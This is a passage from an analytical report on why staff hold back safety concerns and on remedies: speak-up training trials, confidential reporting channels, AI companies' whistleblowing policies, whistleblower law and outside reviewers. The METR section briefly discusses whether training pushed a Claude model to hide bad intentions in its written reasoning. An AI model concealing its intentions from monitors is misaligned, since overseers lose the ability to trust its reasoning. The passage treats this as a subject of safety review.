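The junior researcher in the launch example might report the shortened test if the team lead asked for doubts, or if a course had taught the researcher how to raise them. Both remedies require few resources, and researchers have tested them in experiments, though only outside machine learning. In most of the trials, hospital staff or students went through simulated emergencies and operations. The largest trial involved office workers at a drug company.

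### The surgeon's script

Barzallo Salazar and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up*, ran the clearest trial of how a leader's words affect whether people speak up. Using a keyhole-surgery simulator, they taught 55 medical students to burn tissue before cutting it. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube. The surgeon followed a randomly assigned script, either encouraging, with lines such as "Your opinion is important", or discouraging, with lines such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." Later in the operation, the surgeon told every student to cut without burning first.

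In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students (82%) questioned the order and did not cut, compared with 8 of 27 (30%) in the discouraged group. With groups this small, the true difference could be between about 30 and 75 percentage points, but even 30 would be a large effect from a few sentences. The groups did not differ significantly on personality tests.

The trial had no group with a neutral surgeon, so it can't show how much encouragement adds. The table gives three possibilities.

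| Students who would speak up to a neutral surgeon | Gain from encouragement | Loss from discouragement |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 47 points | 5 points |
| 55% | 27 points | 25 points |
| 75% | 7 points | 45 points |

If the first row is right, companies should teach team leads to invite doubts. But if the last row is right, they should focus on leads who silence people, because leads who are already civil would gain little from reading out an invitation.

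The discouraging script also sounds more like dominance than prestige, since an admired team lead who never slows down doesn't need to tell anyone to save their questions. The trial therefore shows that a leader's words can silence people or encourage them, but not that a leader's apparent certainty has the same effect. The mistake was also unusually clear because the students had just learned the correct order of the two steps, whereas the junior researcher knows only that a test stopped early.

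### Courses in speaking up

Speaking-up training teaches people what to say. Hospitals commonly teach the two-challenge rule, which comes from army aviation, according to Guttman in *Video Transcript*. A crew member who sees a colleague do something unsafe challenges them twice and, if there is still no response, takes over the colleague's critical duties. In the version in *Tool*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, the person who gets no response turns to a supervisor and goes further up the hierarchy if necessary.

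Pian-Smith, Simon and colleagues (2009) taught the two-challenge rule to trainee anaesthesiologists, who then spoke up more to other doctors in simulated obstetric cases. Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, tested a 50-minute workshop on 71 fully qualified anaesthesiologists from five Boston institutions. They randomly assigned 35 to take the workshop before a simulated case and 36 to take it afterwards. During the case, participants had reasons to challenge a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthesiologist. The workshop made no significant difference to how they responded to any of the three.

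The contrast may be partly due to the participants, since trainees expect to be taught and qualified specialists have had years to settle into habits. O'Donovan and McAuliffe also point out that Pian-Smith and colleagues told their trainees they would have opportunities to practise speaking up. Someone who knows this will look for something to object to, which a busy doctor in a real operating room has no particular reason to do. Even with this hint, the trainees did less well than their teachers had expected.

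Raemer and colleagues' trial was too small to rule out a useful effect from the workshop. Suppose a quarter of untrained anaesthesiologists would speak up to a colleague. Raising this to 40% would be well worth a 50-minute workshop, but a trial with 35 people in each group would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the improvement.

The content of a course may also matter. *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) compares trainee anaesthesiologists who were taught specific ways to challenge a supervisor's decision with others who were given general teamwork training. Those who had learned to challenge performed better in a simulated emergency. A company shouldn't assume that a general teamwork course will help its researchers as much as teaching them how to challenge a decision.

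Two more recent studies offer mixed encouragement. Schmutz, Grande and Sax describe one in *Selected Abstracts from the 27th Annual Meeting of the Society in Europe* (2022). Twenty teams of two anaesthetised a dummy patient twice, while a doctor working with the researchers deliberately broke minor hygiene rules. The first time, nobody objected. All the teams then received information about hygiene, and eight also discussed why they hold back and learned a simple formula for objecting. The second time, those eight showed 13% more speaking up than the other twelve. If that figure is a share of teams, it amounts to one team in eight. Participants had rated their confidence that they would speak up at 5.5 out of 7 from the start, although none of them spoke up the first time.

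The other study, *Improving compliance with isolation measures in the operating room* (Stutz and colleagues, 2023), compared simulation with video for teaching infection control. In *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections* (2026), Sriharan, Pillay and colleagues report that the 54 people who practised in a simulation were more willing to speak up than the 31 who watched a video, but that psychological safety did not improve. They judged the randomisation sound but found weaknesses in the blinding and in how the trial concealed upcoming group assignments. If the result holds, practice can make people more willing to speak up even if their team feels no safer.

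### How to tell whether a course worked

O'Donovan and McAuliffe reviewed 14 attempts to improve psychological safety or speaking up in healthcare, and the results were mixed. For questioning, challenging and reporting, they list five studies with improvements, three with mixed results and one with no significant effect. One study is counted under both improvements and mixed results. Only three of the 14 measured psychological safety. Many relied on questionnaires, so participants could score better by learning the right answers without changing their behavior.

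In one of the reviewed studies, O'Connor and colleagues showed newly qualified doctors videos in which senior doctors described situations from their early careers that had tested their assertiveness. Doctors who had taken this training had more positive attitudes towards speaking up to seniors than those who had not, but their behaviour in practical exercises with actors did not significantly improve. An earlier review by Okuyama and colleagues found two studies in which trainees spoke up more after a course and three in which more people said only that they felt able to.

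Counting incidents is more objective but can mislead in another way. Johnson and Kimsey found that a hospital had far fewer near misses and serious events to investigate after their course, which they took as an improvement. Shapiro and colleagues found that staff reported more concerns about unprofessional behaviour over three years, which also counts as an improvement. Both readings are reasonable, because the number of reports depends on how many problems there are and on how many people speak up.

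Suppose a research group has 100 flawed experiments a year and its members report 20% of them, which makes 20 reports. After a speaking-up course they report 40%, but because they also catch problems sooner, only 50 experiments go wrong, so there are still 20 reports. A manager who looked only at the number of reports would conclude that the course had achieved nothing. To find out what had changed, the manager would need an independent estimate of the number of flawed experiments, obtained, for instance, by having outsiders recheck a random sample of experiments.

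### Training the person who hears the concern

Most courses train only the speaker, although the listener decides what happens to a warning. AHRQ's version of the two-challenge rule does require the listener to acknowledge the concern. Barlow, Morse and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of the barriers and enablers for receiving a speaking up message*, studied what makes that difficult.

Researchers ran 22 simulations with 138 clinicians in a large Australian healthcare organisation. In each, a team came to the bedside of a patient who had fallen at home and was due to return there. A junior nurse called Mary, played by someone working with the researchers, was worried that the patient might fall again because nobody had arranged support. An ambulance was already on its way. Mary was polite and wordy in half the simulations and abrupt in the other half. In both versions, she hinted at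 what she wanted without directly asking the team to stop the discharge.

Afterwards the clinicians discussed what had helped them to take in Mary's concern and what had got in the way. Barlow and colleagues counted 150 helpful factors and 106 obstacles when Mary was polite, compared with 135 and 155 when she was abrupt. Helpful factors about the message itself fell from 57 to 6. A researcher who has worried about a launch for two days may well sound abrupt, and may get a worse hearing because of it.

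But much also depended on the listeners. It helped when they assumed that Mary meant well and tried to build rapport with her. They did worse when they listened for something to fix instead of trying to understand, or when they didn't know how to control their own reaction. Barlow and colleagues conclude that courses should give speakers and listeners equal attention and have both rehearse difficult conversations. They did not test such a course. Their participants had also volunteered to play the listeners, and less willing listeners might have reacted worse.

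Listeners respond partly to things the speaker can't control. In *The influence of professional identity on how the receiver receives and responds*, Barlow and colleagues asked 208 clinicians to imagine hearing a concern in two written scenarios. The speaker's profession or seniority and the presence of other people influenced how the clinicians judged the exchange and how they expected to respond. Barlow and colleagues also cite a study of credit unions in which supervisors preferred messages from higher-status employees. If team leads do the same, a junior researcher's well-phrased warning could have less influence than a celebrated colleague's badly phrased one.

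There is little evidence that training listeners works. O'Donovan and McAuliffe mention a case study by Dixon-Woods and colleagues in which leaders were trained to encourage staff to speak up and to have difficult conversations. The leaders became more open and more willing to take staff concerns seriously. This is promising, but the study followed one programme and can't show whether the leaders would have changed without the training.

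### Experiments with managers

Team leads need to keep hearing concerns for years, long after a simulated operation would have ended. In a field experiment reported in *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain*, Coutifaris and Grant (2021) randomly assigned some leaders to ask their teams for feedback and others to talk openly about criticism they had already received. A year later, teams whose leaders had talked about past criticism had more psychological safety, while asking for feedback had no such effect.

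Interviews two years after the experiment suggested why. Leaders who asked for feedback sometimes became defensive or didn't act on it, and the openness faded. Leaders who shared criticism had publicly committed to continuing, and their employees responded by being more open too. This is consistent with the surgeon's script, because a student can respond to an invitation before finding out whether the surgeon meant it, while a team has a year to find out.

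Coutifaris and Grant also conclude that leaders who share criticism they have received do not endanger their reputations for competence. This matters in teams that prize boldness, because a lead who admits a fault gives newcomers an example to follow other than sounding certain. For example, a lead could open a launch review by saying that a colleague had criticised them for announcing the last model's score before anyone had checked it. However, the experiment measured how safe teams felt and did not measure whether anyone later disclosed a risk.

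*Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) reports a larger experiment that gives a better idea of how much a cheap programme can achieve. It took place at Sandoz, then the generic-medicines division of the drug company Novartis. Over six weeks in 2021, managers in two randomly chosen groups received a few emails and a one-page guide to holding regular one-to-one meetings. Managers in the "needs" group were instructed to ask what mattered to each employee in the long run, and those in the "tasks" group to remove obstacles to people's work. Managers in a control group heard only that the company was studying meetings.

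Fernandez Castro's doctoral thesis contains a later version of the results, covering 544 teams with 4,349 employees. The table shows how much scores out of 100 rose or fell compared with the control group. An asterisk marks statistically significant changes.

| Measure | Needs version | Tasks version |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety, all teams | +1.7* | +0.8 |
| Psychological safety, lowest-scoring third at the start | +4.9* | +1.0 |
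| Psychological safety, middle third | +0.6 | +2.9* |
| Psychological safety, highest-scoring third | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Freedom to speak one's mind in the company | +0.1 | −1.2 |

The average gain of 1.7 points is 14% of a standard deviation, enough to move a team from the median to roughly the 56th percentile. The gain is small, but the intervention took little effort, and some managers may have ignored the emails altogether. The difference between the two versions could be due to chance. Teams that started with low scores gained more, which is encouraging because those teams presumably withhold the most, but the researchers treat these subgroup results as exploratory.

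The last row, agreement with the statement "I feel free to speak my mind without fear of negative consequences", is the most discouraging for risk disclosure because neither version clearly changed it. That statement was about the whole company, while the team measure covered only the team and milder things, such as whether employees felt safe sharing feedback with colleagues. A researcher who feels safer with the team lead may therefore be no more willing to contradict the senior managers who can stop a launch.

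Employees whose managers received the needs guide also became more likely to call their manager a role model. Managers may therefore gain prestige by paying attention to people, without having to sound certain or move fast.

### When silence protects a reputation

Courses in speaking up are based on the assumption that people stay silent partly because they don't know what to say. This was true of some healthcare trainees in Carrillo and colleagues' survey, who weren't sure how to word a concern. But the surgical residents who made up answers to look certain presumably knew how to admit that they didn't know.

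In the decision rule, the expected social cost of speaking (C) includes both the awkwardness of objecting and the damage to one's standing. Suppose two researchers each expect speaking up to do 25 units of good and to cause them 15 units of awkwardness. The first also expects to lose 15 units of standing and the second 30, so both stay silent. A course then teaches them a good way to phrase an objection, which cuts the awkwardness to 5. C falls from 30 to 20 for the first researcher, who now speaks up, and from 45 to 35 for the second, who still stays silent. A boldness norm puts more people in the second researcher's position.

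Several results fit this explanation. Most of the students with the encouraging surgeon objected, although the surgeon had taught them no new way to do so. In Raemer and colleagues' trial, teaching qualified anaesthesiologists a way to object made no clear difference. They often said that respect for the other person's experience and expected repercussions had held them back. Such respect sounds like deference to prestige. Only a quarter of them spoke up to the fellow anaesthesiologist, who was in a good position to judge their competence. WFSA's *Patient Safety*, guidance from the world federation of anaesthesiologists' societies, similarly warns that role-play and set phrases do not work on their own, and recommends that institutions also encourage staff to speak up when they are uncertain.

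Other results don't fit the idea that people keep quiet mainly to protect their reputations. Participants in both anaesthesia studies were less likely to speak up to a nurse, whose opinion probably mattered less to their careers than a surgeon's. O'Donovan and McAuliffe suggest that participants did not appreciate the nurse's role. The anaesthesiologists also often mentioned being unsure whether there was a problem, which would hold people back even if nobody were judging them.

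The success of courses for trainees is also hard to reconcile with this explanation. Trainees' careers depend on their seniors, so they should have the most to lose by objecting, yet Friedman and colleagues and Pian-Smith and colleagues both found that training helped them speak up. One possible reason is that trainees who object in a simulator, soon after a lesson on how to challenge people, are doing what the instructors admire, so impression management would make them speak up more. A better test would observe them months later, with a senior doctor who was not involved in the course.

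A course might also reduce the damage that speaking up does to a person's standing if the whole team takes it. When everyone knows the two-challenge rule, a second objection looks more like following procedure and less like disloyalty. This depends on the most admired people knowing the rule and accepting it when someone uses it on them. A company with many research teams could test this by training only the junior members of some teams and everyone in others, including the leads. If people disclosed more flaws only in teams whose leads took the course, a lack of skill was probably not what had kept the juniors quiet.

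## Reporting channels, independent review and legal protection

Training people to speak up does not protect them from their colleagues' judgment when they do. Other remedies offer some protection. A confidential channel hides who raised the concern. A required review makes raising doubts part of someone's job, so colleagues have little reason to see an objection as a sign of timidity or disloyalty. Whistleblower law limits how an employer may punish someone for reporting.

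These devices reduce different parts of the expected social cost (C in the decision rule). Suppose a researcher expects a warning to do 20 units of good, but also expects to lose 25 in admiration and 15 through punishment by the employer. A perfectly enforced law removes the punishment, but the researcher still stays silent because the remaining 25 is more than 20. A confidential channel with a one-in-five chance of exposure reduces both losses, cutting C from 40 to 8. The researcher then reports, even if managers give an unnamed warning less weight and the expected good falls to 14. But if only five people have seen the log file and the chance of exposure is 60%, C is 24 and the researcher stays silent again. If a reviewer asks how many attempts the test completed, the researcher has to choose between answering truthfully and misleading somebody, instead of between reporting and staying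 silent.

### Confidential reporting in aviation and hospitals

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting programme the next year, but soon recognised that pilots would hesitate to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So it had NASA collect the reports instead, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976.

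Pilots give NASA their names so that its analysts can call them with questions before removing anything that identifies them. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except in cases involving an accident or a crime. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The reporting system has received more than two million reports, recently about 100,000 a year, and NASA has sent out thousands of alerts about hazards that pilots described.

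Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to report, so the total number of reports can't show how many pilots overcame a fear for their reputation. A researcher who reports a colleague's unfinished test gains nothing comparable. A pilot among hundreds of thousands is also harder to identify than a researcher in a small team.

After Robert Francis's 2015 review of how hospitals treated whistleblowers, National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England had to appoint Freedom to Speak Up guardians, who take concerns in confidence and follow them up. Guardians recorded about 7,000 cases in 2017–18 and about 32,000 in 2023–24. Most people were willing to give a guardian their name, as only about a tenth of the recent cases were anonymous. In about 4% of cases, the person said they had suffered for speaking up. Fewer than one case in five involved patient safety, and many more involved colleagues' behaviour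 or staff wellbeing.

The rise in cases may not reflect greater trust in the system. In the NHS staff survey, about 62% of staff felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them in both 2021 and 2023, while the guardians' yearly caseload grew by more than half. Only about half of staff were confident that their organisation would address a concern.

In July 2025 the government accepted a recommendation by Penny Dash, who had reviewed England's patient-safety bodies, to close the National Guardian's Office and move its work elsewhere. Local guardians were to stay. The national office trained the guardians and published the case numbers, so whoever takes over this work will decide whether outsiders can still track those numbers.

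A reporting channel also has to work quickly when harm is imminent. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* (Sur, Besa and colleagues, 2025) describes a New Jersey hospital where a cardiologist insisted on a heart drug that was unsafe for the patient. Nurses and pharmacists knew this and objected emphatically, but the patient received the drug and developed a life-threatening heart rhythm. Reviewers concluded that the nurses had no clear way to appeal immediately to someone above the cardiologist. The hospital then made a list of senior people to call, in order, with their phone numbers.

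Sur and colleagues surveyed the nursing staff starting about a year later. Of the 128 respondents they analysed, 89 had at some time feared that a doctor's or other provider's actions could harm a patient, and 48 of those had hesitated because they didn't know whom to contact. Better information might have been enough for these 48, regardless of any concern for their reputations. About a quarter of respondents had used the new pathway, and 88% said they would feel comfortable using it. Yet almost half were unsure how to use it, and over a third had never heard of it. The copies of the pathway on the wards' walls left out the telephone numbers, which only supervisors carried.

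Only about 9% of the roughly 1,400 eligible staff answered the survey, and those who did were probably more interested in safety than the rest. Thirty-four respondents, or 2.4% of eligible staff, had used the pathway, but nobody knows how many non-respondents had. The survey relied on self-reports and did not check what happened to any patient. Two respondents raised the possibility of retaliation, though one added that a recent incident had led to none.

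### What OpenAI's policy protects

AI companies have begun to publish their own reporting rules. OpenAI did so in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit terms, and replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one in January 2026. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns and outsourced workers. They can report anonymously through an "Integrity Line", and the compliance team can reply without learning who they are. OpenAI forbids retaliation, including a pattern of isolating someone because they raised a concern. Staff may also go to outside authorities without telling the company.

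Under the policy, OpenAI may formally investigate misconduct such as fraud or harassment, but it handles safety concerns differently. The compliance team consults experts to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can then pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal advisory group or a committee of the board. Whether the decision-makers have enough information is the right question in the launch example, because management doesn't know that the capability test stopped after a tenth of its attempts.

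Reporting channels can be too slow to raise a concern before a launch. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days, but it sets no such deadlines for safety concerns. Even if the two-day target applied, a report made on Tuesday might not be acknowledged until Thursday, the day of the launch.

OpenAI's definition of retaliation also excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Every employer needs an exception like this so that it can still give a poor review to someone who has filed a report. But a manager who gives a challenger a lower rating, as managers in Burris's studies did, may sincerely believe the rating is fair. Colleagues may also admire the challenger less, which no policy could treat as retaliation.

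OpenAI's policy lists former employees as protected only in its appendix for the European Union (EU). Outside the EU, the policy does not protect people who go to the press, and it lists media leaks as an example of misconduct. When OpenAI (2026) announced the policy, it said that current and former staff still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is a fairly favourable assessment of the new policy by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI company staff who want to raise concerns. AIWI had sent OpenAI comments on the earlier version, and found that the new one significantly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. It still found no way to appeal against an outcome, and no assurance that staff could go to court to enforce the promise of no retaliation, beyond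 the rights the law already gives them.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025, but it covers only breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how Anthropic manages severe risks, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Other policies, which were not public, covered other misconduct. A researcher who finds that leaked test questions inflated a reasoning score would probably have to report it through another channel.

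Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists three channels for staff: one for emergencies, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Suggestions and warnings go to different places, which makes sense if listeners respond less well to warnings than to suggestions, as Liang and colleagues argued.

Reports of a breach go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves decisions to train and release models. The officer may therefore receive a complaint about a launch they approved. According to AIWI, reports about the officer's own conduct go to Anthropic's president instead, but a junior researcher might not know who was at fault.

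Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own, though Google's general code of conduct is public and forbids retaliation. The company described strict internal rules in a questionnaire, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). It promised to acknowledge a report within seven days, give an update within 30 and report the outcome within 90. It also said the rules forbid specific forms of retaliation, including exclusion from meetings and blacklisting in the industry. Exclusion from meetings is close to the loss of standing a researcher might fear, but outsiders can't read the rule against it.

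Microsoft uses its existing company-wide reporting channels for concerns about its framework for managing severe AI risks. These channels allow anonymous reports, and the company promises protection from retaliation.

### Two sets of scores

Twelve companies have published frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria drawn from Campos and colleagues' risk-management proposals. On the criterion for speak-up culture, Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90%, Microsoft and xAI scored 75%, and the other eight companies scored 25% or less.

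The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates whistleblowing policies on 29 points, using published documents and companies' survey answers.

| Company | Speak-up score, Stelling and colleagues | Policy score, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 5.7 out of 10 |
| Microsoft | 75% | Not rated |
| xAI | 75% | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | 25% | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 25% or less | 5.6 |
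| Meta | 25% or less | 4.7 |

The two assessments differ because they are based on different documents. xAI promises in its framework to protect whistleblowers but has published no detailed policy. OpenAI has a detailed policy, but Stelling and colleagues scored only its framework, which doesn't commit to non-retaliation. A reader who saw only one column could badly misjudge either company.

The index also contains at least one doubtful score. It gives OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although the Integrity Line offers it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and that only five of the nine companies in the index answered its survey.

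Neither score measures behaviour, and Stelling and colleagues stress that a company may do more or less than it has written down. For example, the institute considers the quality of Meta's policy reasonable, but Meta obtained a ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir about the company or disparaging Meta, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Although the memoir is not a report about a dangerous model, an employee who has read about the case may not be much reassured by a written policy.

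### Making doubt part of the job

An independent technical authority is supposed to look for problems itself, so it doesn't depend on someone deciding to use a confidential channel. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch worked for managers who had a customer to satisfy. After the loss of Columbia, investigators recommended a separate engineering authority that would control technical requirements and all exceptions to them, and would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA now has separate lines of authority for engineering, safety and health, and a dissenting engineer can appeal up each of them.

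An engineer whose job is to object loses less standing by objecting, because colleagues can't infer from the objection that the engineer is timid. But colleagues may come to treat the objections as routine, and bold researchers may not want the job.

AI companies have few posts of this kind. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 companies zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic scored well for having an executive in charge of risk. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence about a model and makes recommendations. But OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group, so its members, whose job is to raise doubts, cannot stop a launch. A board committee can reverse the leaders' decision.

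An employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who thinks the agency has made a wrong technical decision has a formal right to file a "differing professional opinion". A panel examines it, usually with one member chosen from names the employee proposed, and a senior official makes a written decision. The employee can appeal. The procedure requires the agency to respond to the employee's argument, but it doesn't keep the employee anonymous.

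The agency employs around 3,000 people but handles only a handful of these cases in a typical year. Michael Peck, the agency's former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed one in 2013, arguing that the plant was not meeting its licence conditions in light of new findings about nearby earthquake faults. The panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in 2014.

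Joram Hopenfeld, an engineer at the agency, did somewhat better but waited much longer. Hopenfeld had warned since the early 1990s about cracks in steam generator tubes. In 2001 a panel of the agency's independent advisers judged the existing approach adequate overall, but found that several of Hopenfeld's points deserved more work. A ten-year wait may be tolerable for a question about ageing pipes, but an AI company might replace its model several times in that period.

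### Safety cases and outside reviewers

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind's framework provides for safety cases, but Stelling and colleagues noticed that the commitment to update them had weakened. In an earlier version, the company promised to update each safety case through further testing and threat analysis, whereas in the newer one it says only that it may do so if monitoring after release shows a need.

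A safety case breaks a general claim into smaller ones that a reviewer can check. For the model in the launch example, it might look like this:

1. The model is safe to release on Thursday.
2. One reason is that it cannot break into computer networks without help.
3. The evidence is a test in which it failed every attempt.
4. The test ran enough attempts to reveal the ability if the model had it.

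The fourth claim is false, and nobody had to state it in the launch summary. A reviewer who asks for the number of attempts gives the junior researcher a chance to disclose the problem by answering. The safety case also puts the burden of proof back on the people who want to launch, a protection Thiokol's engineers had lost by the end of their call with NASA.

A safety case can fail badly if the people writing it already believe its conclusion. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the type the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry found that the document's writers had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. They had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and the independent adviser had not caught the failure.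 A research team that admires boldness could write a similar document about its own model, especially if the team lead it admires does the writing.

Outside reviewers depend less on the team's approval. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 model posed very little risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not pushed the model to hide bad intentions in its written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

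The correction came out without anyone at Anthropic having to interrupt a meeting. It did not threaten a launch, because METR still agreed that the risk was low. METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

METR was blunter in its later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion in a February 2026 risk report. One problem was that a survey cited in the report had too small a sample. An employee might have hesitated to write that about a colleague's work. But outsiders rely on companies for access to models and documents, and Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies had committed to letting outside evaluators publish without interference.

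Outside tests also need to happen before a company's staff come to rely on a model. In the survey for the Future of Life Institute's index, OpenAI said that outside safety tests finished only after its own staff were widely using the model. A tester who finds a danger at that stage has to ask staff to give up a tool they already use. The institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before that use becomes widespread.

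### What the law protects

Two recent laws specifically protect whistleblowers at AI companies. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to companies that train the largest models. The EU's AI Act extends an older whistleblower directive to cover breaches of the Act.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Protection began | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
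| Who is covered | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, job applicants and former staff |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act | A breach of the AI Act |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and certain people with authority in the company | The company, a national or EU authority, and the public in limited circumstances |

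SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It also requires the largest developers to let covered staff report anonymously inside the company, and to send them monthly updates on the investigation. AIWI noted in January 2026 that OpenAI's policy didn't mention the monthly updates, although the company may provide them anyway. OpenAI opens its anonymous channel to all staff, not only those the law covers.

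SB 53 might not protect the junior researcher in the launch example. They found the unfinished test while checking something else, and assessing such risks may not be part of their job. They also can't point to a specific danger, because the test is too short to show whether there is one. They would have a better case if the company had published a misleading statement about the risk or broken its own safety framework, since either can violate SB 53. The EU's law would cover the researcher, but only for a report about a breach of the AI Act, and carelessness is not always a breach.

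The US Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, which protects people who report financial wrongdoing, does not protect those who complain only inside their company. A proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would help AI staff, but Congress had not passed it as of AIWI's January 2026 review.

Reporting inside the company may also carry a higher risk of retaliation than going straight to a regulator, because an employer can't punish someone it doesn't know has reported. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers reported internally first, as did 95% of those in its documented retaliation cases. Applied to a single population, these figures would mean that people who first reported internally were about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight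 to the regulator, but one figure covers successful cases and the other covers retaliation cases, so the true ratio could be quite different.

Even if everyone obeyed them, whistleblower laws would protect a researcher's job better than their reputation. A researcher dismissed for reporting a risk can ask a court to reverse the dismissal. It would be much harder to prove that colleagues stopped asking the researcher for advice because of the report, and a court could not order them to start again.

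### Reports, outcomes and trust

No report under SB 53 or the whistleblower provisions of the EU AI Act is publicly known, though some may exist, since both laws allow confidential reports. California's attorney general must publish anonymised figures on reports from covered employees every year from January 2027, which should give the first official count.

The index gave all nine companies zero for measuring whether their reporting systems work. A company could publish the number of reports, the share that were anonymous, how many people suffered retaliation and how satisfied the people who reported were, without revealing details of any case. AIWI suggests such measures. Anthropic has promised to monitor its system but had not published results when AIWI reviewed its policy.

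The only figure available comes from Anthropic, which told METR in 2025 that it had received no reports of breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage risks. There may have been no breaches, or staff may not have reported them. Suppose an outsider starts out thinking that there were either no breaches or two, with equal probability. If staff trust the channel enough to report 90% of breaches, the absence of reports should make the outsider 99% sure that there were none. If staff report only 30%, the outsider should be only 67% sure.

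Trust in reporting channels matters as much as the number of reports, but even less is known about it. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* says that many current and former staff interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's whistleblowing system, though people who agree to such interviews may be unusually dissatisfied. AIWI and Coventry University have developed a survey of AI company staff, but AIWI intends to use it for its own strategy and for research on the field, not to compare companies.

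The Future of Life Institute proposes that at least 70% of a company's staff should agree, in an anonymous survey, that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The NHS would fall short, at about 62% on a similar question, despite having guardians and tens of thousands of recorded cases. An AI company could survey its own staff now and ask separately about fear of punishment and fear of looking timid. If the second fear were much more common, most staff who keep quiet would still do so under better legal protection.

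## Changing what earns credit

Anonymous channels and whistleblower laws protect people from a boldness norm without changing it. A company can also try to change what its staff admire by giving credit for admitting a mistake, asking for help or finding a fault. An oil company appears to have done this with workers known for their toughness, and scientists have tried similar changes on a smaller scale in how they publish and check papers. The measured results all come from outside machine learning, although machine learning conferences have begun to adopt some of the publishing reforms.

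### Two oil platforms

According to Harvard Magazine's *Manhood Reconsidered*, older workers on oil platforms in the Gulf of Mexico remembered foremen who were "kind of like a pack of lions". The man in charge was whoever could outperform, out-shout and out-intimidate the others, and anyone who didn't posture could expect ridicule. People did not ask for help or admit mistakes. When Robin Ely of Harvard Business School visited in 2001, she phoned her colleague and asked, "Where's the masculinity?!" The burly men she had met talked readily about their fears and limitations.

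In *An organizational approach to undoing gender* (2010), Ely and Debra Meyerson of Stanford University tried to explain the change. According to Lee (2013), they visited two platforms five times each over 19 months to interview the men, who made up about 90% of the workforce. A woman on the research team also trained and worked there for a month as an entry-level production operator.

The company had started a safety programme in the mid-1990s. It taught every worker how to shut the platform down and told them to do so if they thought it was unsafe to continue. It had once rewarded "the biggest baddest roughnecks", but now it passed over overly aggressive men for promotion because they discouraged others from speaking up. One platform set up a "Millionaire Club" to honour workers whose mistakes had cost the company $1 million.

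An operator told the researchers that the most respected employee was one who knew what he was doing or, if he didn't, took the time to find out. When a man said on a bumpy helicopter ride that he didn't feel safe, the others tried to fix the problem instead of mocking him.

The old foremen ruled largely by dominance, so the study is partly about a company getting rid of bullies. But the operator was describing prestige, which people no longer earned by seeming certain. The company wanted fewer injuries and hadn't set out to make anyone less macho. Ely thinks that workers would have resisted a campaign against machismo.

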